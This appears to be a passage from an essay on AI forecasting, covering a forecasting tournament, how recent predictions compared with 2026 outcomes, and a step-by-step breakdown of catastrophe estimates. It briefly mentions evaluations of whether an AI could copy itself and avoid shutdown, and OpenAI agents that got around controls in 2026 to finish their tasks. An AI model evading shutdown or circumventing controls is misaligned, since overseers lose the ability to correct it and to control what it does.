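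The participants explained their views with much the same comparison cases that other people use. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and cited the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. In the discussion of the results, one reader suggested that the worried side relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that this might be true, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

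Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Answering one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy over the next few years would matter even less. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world rather than higher test scores. The OpenAI agents that got around controls in 2026 are closer to what they asked for, though those agents were trying to finish their tasks, not to escape.

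### How recent forecasts have fared

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

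| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes four times in five, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
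| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose the forecasts and has long argued that powerful AI may come soon, so a sceptic might have chosen different ones. But the first two rows show his own mistakes, and his guesses had been higher than most.

Mathematics surprised people more than anything else. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave it only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30 percent. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the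 few who saw the progress coming, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". Some doubters have since changed their minds. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded his bet that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a leading journal.

Forecasts about the economy have held up much better. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment, and by October 2026 it had not. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists expected growth and employment to stay close to their historical trends until 2030. They gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at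 many mental and physical tasks.

Even if progress is that rapid, the experts in the survey expected American growth to rise only to about 4 percent a year, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of that fall. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* traced their disagreement mainly to different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less to how soon it would arrive. The economists answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and after so many underestimates their 14 percent may be too low. But many forecasters have so far been badly wrong about AI's abilities and still right about growth.

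### Have the worried cried wolf?

People who worry about AI have also made some large mistakes. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would cause human extinction by default. Around 2001, the institute he had co-founded guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts were wrong. Yudkowsky has since disowned much of his early writing, but anyone who lists Hanson's or Caplan's failed predictions should list these too.

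Yudkowsky later did better on a narrower question. In 2021 he gave AI more than a 16 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano gave it 8 percent. Both estimates were too low, but Yudkowsky's was higher than the forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted the mistake (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*). *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five predictions by August and counted four as misses, including Hinton's and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website picks the most publicized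 predictions, so the failure rate it reports is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Most of these predictions were about how fast AI would become useful, not whether it would be dangerous.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a better test because it contains many dated predictions. It describes AI that takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, and by July 2026 they had raised this figure to about 75 percent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at. Most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress by more than the scenario overestimated it. The catastrophe it describes as one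 possible ending is set in the future, so that part can't be tested yet.

The accusation of crying wolf is usually more specific. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people discount warnings from AI safety advocates because companies keep releasing new systems and no catastrophe follows. This would be a serious failure if advocates had predicted that those particular systems would cause a catastrophe, but the examples usually cited are not predictions of that kind.

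In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news. That warning now looks exaggerated, but it was not about extinction. In March 2023 an open letter called for laboratories to pause. They did not, and they have since trained many more powerful systems without a catastrophe, though the signers had not said that the next model would cause one.

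The weakest proposals set a threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, recommended strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, arguing that such models might threaten human survival if they had the wrong goals. Meta had already trained Llama 2 with more than 10^23 operations, and anyone could download it. The lower threshold was almost certainly too low. People who propose such rules bear some of the blame even if they only meant to be careful, because a rule implies a judgement about danger even when it gives no date.

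The more likely someone thought an AI catastrophe was, the more its absence so far counts against their judgement. Someone who thought each of ten new generations of models had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would expect to see none about 90 percent of the time. At 20 percent each, the chance of seeing none would be 11 percent. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore good evidence that the models of 2023 were not very dangerous, but it does almost nothing to weaken the case for precautions against a small risk.

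Yudkowsky's warning that building superhumanly smart AI would probably kill everyone is harder to score, because he refuses to say when. Like the atomic scientists' warning of 1946, it also depends on a condition that nobody has yet met. Leaving out a date is honest if he doesn't know one, but it means that no amount of waiting can prove the forecast wrong. Hinton has been more exact. In 2023 he expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so he will have been wrong if it has not appeared by 2043.

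Hanson told AI Impacts he was worried that so many people were sounding the alarm before the problem was acute, because the public might learn to treat such fears as mistaken and ignore them when they mattered.

### From test scores to catastrophe

Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough that it no longer makes sense to treat it as another overhyped technology. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent before they occurred, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. Expecting AI to disappoint, as carbon capture did, was a reasonable starting point in 2022, but there has since been a great deal of evidence against it.

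A catastrophe would take more than capable AI, though. The sceptics and worried participants of 2023 differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that endangered them, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The probabilities in this table are invented so that each column multiplies to roughly one group's median. Each probability applies only if everything in the rows above it has come true.

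| Step | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people by 2100 | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| It develops goals that endanger people | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| It is able to cause a catastrophe | 30 percent | 70 percent |
| Society fails to prevent it | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |

Suppose the results of 2026 convinced both people that AI would certainly far surpass humans by 2100. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 0.6 percent and the worried forecaster's to 25 percent. They would no longer disagree about AI's abilities, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of about forty.

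The sceptic should probably raise the estimate further, because faster progress also leaves society less time to prepare. If the sceptic therefore doubled the chance that society fails, the estimate would become 1.2 percent, ten times the original figure. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will develop dangerous goals and could act on them successfully, which mathematics and physics tests cannot measure.
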